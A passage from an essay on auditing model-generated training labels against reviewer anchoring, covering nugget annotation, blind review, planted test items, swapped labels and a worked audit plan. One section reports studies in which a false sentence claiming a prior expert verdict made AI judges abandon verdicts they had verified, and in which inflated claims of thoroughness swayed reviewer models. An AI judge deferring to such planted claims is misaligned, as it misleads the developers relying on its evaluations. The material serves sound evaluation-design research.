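A different arrangement gives people and the model separate jobs. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz) describes a tool for evaluating systems that answer questions with long texts. Experts decide which pieces of information, or "nuggets", an answer should contain or avoid, and a language model only looks for them in the answers.

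1. An expert reads answers from several systems, in random order and without the systems' names. She highlights a passage that matters or writes a note about it. In Dietz's example, which concerns the popularity of avocados, she notes "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity."
2. She marks the point as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. The model rewrites her note as a question that makes sense by itself, such as how demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico. She can edit the wording.
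4. The model finds passages that match the question and grades each match from 1 to 5. If it finds too many or too few, she rewords the question.
5. The model checks every answer against every nugget, and the expert examines the resulting scores.

The model never suggests what matters, so the expert has no proposed label to accept. For the Moon item, the expert might write "Avoid: wording that makes the Moon's role sound doubtful." The model would then search the responses for such wording, which is a narrower task than judging honesty.

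The model could still introduce its own interpretation when it rewrites the note or looks for matches. Suppose a reviewer writes "should sound sure about settled facts", and the model turns this into "Does the response express an appropriate level of certainty?" A model that treats hedging as always appropriate would then give the Moon response full marks. The reviewer could notice this in the fourth step's preview, but only if she compares the matches with her original note. The final check is also weak, because the expert can adjust the criteria until the scores fit her impression of the systems, so a good fit is not an independent test of either.

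Nuggets are also specific to one question, so they suit a developer comparing fifty answers to the same question much better than one with 10,000 different questions. A developer could instead write criteria for types of question, such as one list for settled facts and another for predictions, but that would extend Dietz's method. Dietz presents a working prototype but no experiment comparing it with other kinds of review. The design follows sensibly from the evidence on anchoring, but nobody has shown that it catches more errors.

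### Fully independent review and locked first passes

Dietz accepts that fully independent review removes the anchor but argues that it leaves people to do a hard job without support. Even well-trained experts tire, judge similar items inconsistently and overlook details. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study also rated the task as harder without the AI and were less keen to use the version without it again.

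Graders' standards also shift with the outputs they see. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* credits Shankar and colleagues (2024) with documenting this and naming it "criteria drift". In the invented audit, a reviewer might pass several hedged answers before one about the Moon makes her realise that a needless caveat can break the principle. She now understands the principle better, but her earlier labels follow a standard she no longer holds.

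Developers can reduce this drawback with fairly little effort. Before the audit, they could hold a practice round on items outside the sample and settle the questions it raises. They could also have each reviewer label 20 of her early items again at the end. If she labels many of them differently the second time, she needs to go back over the rest.

Reviewers can also influence one another, and locking their first judgments before they confer prevents this. In *BiAxisBias*, a study of how social bias in language models varies with the way researchers ask about it, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) had two annotators separately code the same 380 responses. The team settled disagreements, using the same written rubric, only after both sets of labels were fixed. They could then report how much the annotators had agreed with each other and how well they matched the final labels.

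Without the lock, the more confident reviewer might persuade the other that the Moon response is fine, and the developer would never learn that they had disagreed. The procedure requires two people to read every item and a third to settle their differences.

### Checking death certificates before AI

The US National Center for Health Statistics measured what happens when checkers can see the work they are checking. The Center processed almost two million death certificates a year. Its coders converted the conditions doctors listed on them into numbers from a standard classification of diseases. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, compared ways of checking these codes on 8,973 certificates that the Center had processed in 1974 and 1975.

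Ten of the Center's better coders did a dependent review, in which they could see the original codes. To establish the correct codes, the researchers had one of six experts code each certificate without seeing anyone else's codes. Judged against the experts' codes, the original coders had made 1,180 errors, or 4.27% of all codes.

| Result of the dependent review | Number of codes |
|---|---|
| Errors that the checkers found | 811 |
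| Errors that they missed | 369 |
| Right codes that they marked as wrong | 357 |
| Total that they reported as errors | 1,168 |

The checkers' total implied an error rate of 4.24%, almost exactly the true rate. But they had missed 31% of the errors, and the total was close only because they had wrongly marked nearly as many correct codes as errors. A manager who looked only at the error rate would have judged the review excellent. If the original coders had misunderstood one rule, many of the resulting errors could have been among the 369 that the checkers missed.

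The checkers also worked under unusually favourable conditions. They knew that the researchers would examine their work, and they were exempt from the Center's usual cash awards for high output. Harris and French cite other studies in which dependent checkers missed between 30% and 70% of errors, depending on how hard the coding was. In the Center's routine work, the measured error rate was 2.5% in 1973 under dependent review and 3.2% in 1974 under independent review. The staff and coding instructions were virtually the same in both years, so the higher figure probably reflects the change of method, though this wasn't a randomized comparison.

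Seeing other people's codes influenced even the experts. Each of the six worked on some batches alone and on others with the codes of the original coder and one other coder visible. After the researchers adjusted for the experts' own errors, the estimated error rate of the original coders was 4.27% when the experts worked alone and 3.60% when they could see the other codes.

The Center's usual independent method, in which three coders worked separately and the majority's code counted as correct, also had faults. When two coders outvoted the third, the expert found the third coder's answer acceptable in 23% of cases. That share was 41% for certificates that at least one expert thought people could reasonably code in several ways. When coders split on an ambiguous principle, someone therefore needs to read the item, since the majority may not be right.

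The study also tested a cheaper method in which two people code separately and an expert rules only on their disagreements. It gave the lowest estimate, 3.05%, because an error went unnoticed whenever both coders made it. An audit with two independent reviewers should therefore have its adjudicator read some of the items they agreed on.

In this study, people checked other people's work, and the ten checkers didn't also review the same certificates blind, so we can't say how many of the 369 errors they missed because they could see the codes. The study is still a useful warning because it had a trusted answer for every item, which audits of training data usually lack.

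### Planted errors

An auditor without an answer key for the real items can use a small number of test items with known answers. Someone who knows what the developer meant writes the test items, and the software mixes them with the real ones. The test items must include the errors that a misread principle would produce, because Beck and colleagues' participants caught most slips but few misunderstandings.

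The test set also needs correctly labeled items, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Four kinds of item are enough to distinguish the developer's reading of the principle about certainty from the model's.

| Test item | Right label | Label from a model that always hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Settled question, hedged answer | Violates | Complies |
| Settled question, plain answer | Complies | Violates |
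| Open question, hedged answer | Complies | Complies |
| Open question, overconfident answer | Violates | Violates |

In a dependent review, the software shows the labels in the last column, half of which are wrong, with fluent rationales supporting them. In an independent review, it shows only the question and the answer. A reviewer who has understood the principle will label all four kinds correctly. If she labels the open questions well but gets both kinds of settled question wrong, she is applying the principle the same way the model does. If she does this while the labels are hidden, seeing the model's labels can't be the cause.

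Planted errors can only test for misreadings that somebody thought of, so an audit still needs real items drawn at random. They may also be easier to catch than the model's own errors, in which case the catch rate overstates how well reviewers catch real ones. Reviewers who know about the test may work harder than usual, as the Center's checkers probably did. Developers also have to remove the planted items before training.

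### Split samples and swapped labels

The earlier estimate of the adoption share compares reviewers who work blind with reviewers who see the labels. If the two groups judge different items, the items have to be assigned at random. Otherwise a project manager might send the hard items to the better reviewers, and the groups would differ for reasons unrelated to the labels.

Deliberately swapped labels provide another estimate. Agudo and colleagues reversed their supposed AI's verdict in a third of the cases, and Rastogi and colleagues did the same to some of their AI's predictions. In an audit, half of the reviewers who see an item could see the model's label and the other half the opposite label. The developer then calculates

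pull = (share who choose "complies" when shown "complies") − (share who choose "complies" when shown "violates")

Suppose 70% of people would label an item "complies" if they thought about it themselves, and reviewers adopt whatever label they see 60% of the time. When the screen shows "complies", .60 + .40 × .70 = 88% of reviewers choose "complies". When it shows "violates", .40 × .70 = 28% do. The difference is .60, the adoption share. The 70% cancels out, so the developer can measure adoption without an answer key or a blind group. This works for any item under the simple model in which people either adopt the label or ignore it.

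Swapping labels is a less reliable test with real reviewers. Someone shown an absurd label may become suspicious of all the others, and a model told to defend the opposite label may write an unconvincing rationale for it. Swapping labels also misleads the reviewers, so a developer should tell them beforehand that some labels are deliberately wrong, although this will probably make them more careful than usual. The developer must also keep swapped labels out of the training data.

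Whichever test a developer chooses, the independent group should consist of people who have never read the model's rationales, since Vicente and Matute's participants kept making an AI's error after its help had ended. In a long project, each dependent review leaves fewer people eligible for the independent group, so a developer should do the independent work first or recruit new people for it.

### A second model as the reviewer

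Model reviewers anchor too, so giving the review to another model does not avoid the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as judges of whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could run code and inspect files. One false sentence in the instructions, claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In most such cases involving the two Claude models, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts cut one judge's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. It also cut helpful reversals from 30% to 12%, because the false sentence had sometimes corrected a wrong verdict, either by luck or by prompting a better check. A proposed label is also an earlier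 verdict, so the software should hide it from model reviewers as well.

A rationale can also push a model reviewer the other way, toward rejecting good work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error, and varied how thoroughly the recommending model claimed to have checked its work. The reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors whatever the claims. But as the claims grew more detailed, some reviewers rejected more of the good recommendations, and the most susceptible model's rate of wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%. The two frontier models barely changed. All five would have looked excellent in a test that used only planted errors. Hiding labels and rationales would remove both influences, but a second model may still share the first one's misreading.

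### An audit plan for the 10,000 items

The developer in the invented example could combine these methods. Suppose it has 12 reviewers who have never seen the model's rationales, and each can make 150 judgments. At two minutes per judgment, each person would need five hours, best spread over several sessions.

Before anyone looks at the model's labels, the people who wrote the principle explain it to the reviewers and discuss a practice round with them. They also list the misreadings they can imagine, including "always hedge", and write 100 test items, 25 of each kind in the table above. Next, the developer draws 1,000 of the 10,000 items at random and randomly assigns 500 to each group, along with the reviewers.

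| | Independent group | Dependent group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 8 | 4 |
| Items from the data | 500, with two reviewers each | 500, with one reviewer each |
| Test items | All 100, with two reviewers each | All 100, with one reviewer each |
| On the screen | Principle, question and response | The same, plus a label and rationale |

The dependent group shows how informative an agreement rate from dependent review is. It is worth including only if the developer has relied on such review before or wants to use it for the remaining items. Otherwise, the group's four reviewers should join the independent group.

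Suppose, as before, that 12% of labels are wrong, that independent reviewers reject 70% of wrong labels and 5% of right ones, and that the adoption share in the dependent group is .6. For a fair comparison, the developer uses one randomly chosen judgment per item from the independent group. The results would be roughly as follows.

| Result | Independent group | Dependent group |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on 500 real items | 87.2% | 94.9% |
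| Test items with a wrong model label, labelled correctly (of 50) | 35 | 14 |
| Test items with a right model label, labelled incorrectly (of 50) | 2 or 3 | 1 |

The gap in agreement is 7.7 percentage points. With 500 items in each group, chance alone would produce a gap larger than about 3.5 points only one time in twenty. The estimated adoption share is .6, with a 95% interval from about .4 to .7, but the uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests because one very trusting person among the four dependent reviewers could change the result considerably.

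Once the first passes are locked, someone who helped write the principle reads every real item that at least one independent reviewer rejected. If each item has two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated, these should include about 55 of the 60 wrong labels in their sample and about 43 right ones. She also reads 50 items on which both reviewers agreed with the model, because the Center has found shared errors among such items. The software should show her the competing labels without revealing which is the model's.

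She then needs to sort the confirmed errors by type of question. Suppose that 100 of the 500 items are settled questions and that all 60 wrong labels fall among them. A single independent reading would reject about 44 of those 100 labels but only about 20 of the other 400, too large a difference to look like scattered slips. If dependent reviewers deferred equally on every item, they would reject about 18 of the 100 and 8 of the 400, and a careful reader could still see the pattern. But if they deferred mostly on wrong labels, as in the earlier example, and caught only about four of the 60, the developer would probably fix those four items and move on.

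Detecting a rarer misreading takes a larger sample. If only 1% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 500 would contain about five wrong labels. One independent reading would have about a two-in-three chance of catching at least three of them, compared with about one in six for a dependent reading with an adoption share of .6. In general, dependent reviewers with that adoption share need to review two and a half times as many items as independent reviewers to catch the same number of errors.

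The developer should decide before the audit which results will make it distrust the agreement rate. If the groups' agreement rates differ by more than 3.5 percentage points, it should discard the 94.9% figure and work from the independent group's judgments. It should also distrust the rate if the groups differ widely on the test items, even if they agree with the model equally often on the real ones, because people may defer mainly where the model is wrong. In the example, the independent reviewers' catch rate for planted errors is 42 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 18 points.

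If neither result occurs, reviewers may still be deferring. An audit of this size would usually miss an adoption share of .2, which would hide a fifth of the reviewers' objections. A developer needs several times as many items in each group to rule out a share that large.

The independent group can also fail. Suppose its reviewers label only 15 of the 50 planted errors correctly. They are then rejecting 30% of wrong labels instead of 70%, and their agreement with the model on the real items would be about 92%, which looks better than the 87.2% from reviewers who understood the principle. The dependent group's agreement might be close to 92% too, so comparing the groups would not reveal the problem. Only the planted errors would show that both groups had missed the misreading. The developer would then have to explain the principle again, with examples of needless hedging, and repeat the audit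 with new reviewers before trusting any agreement rate.
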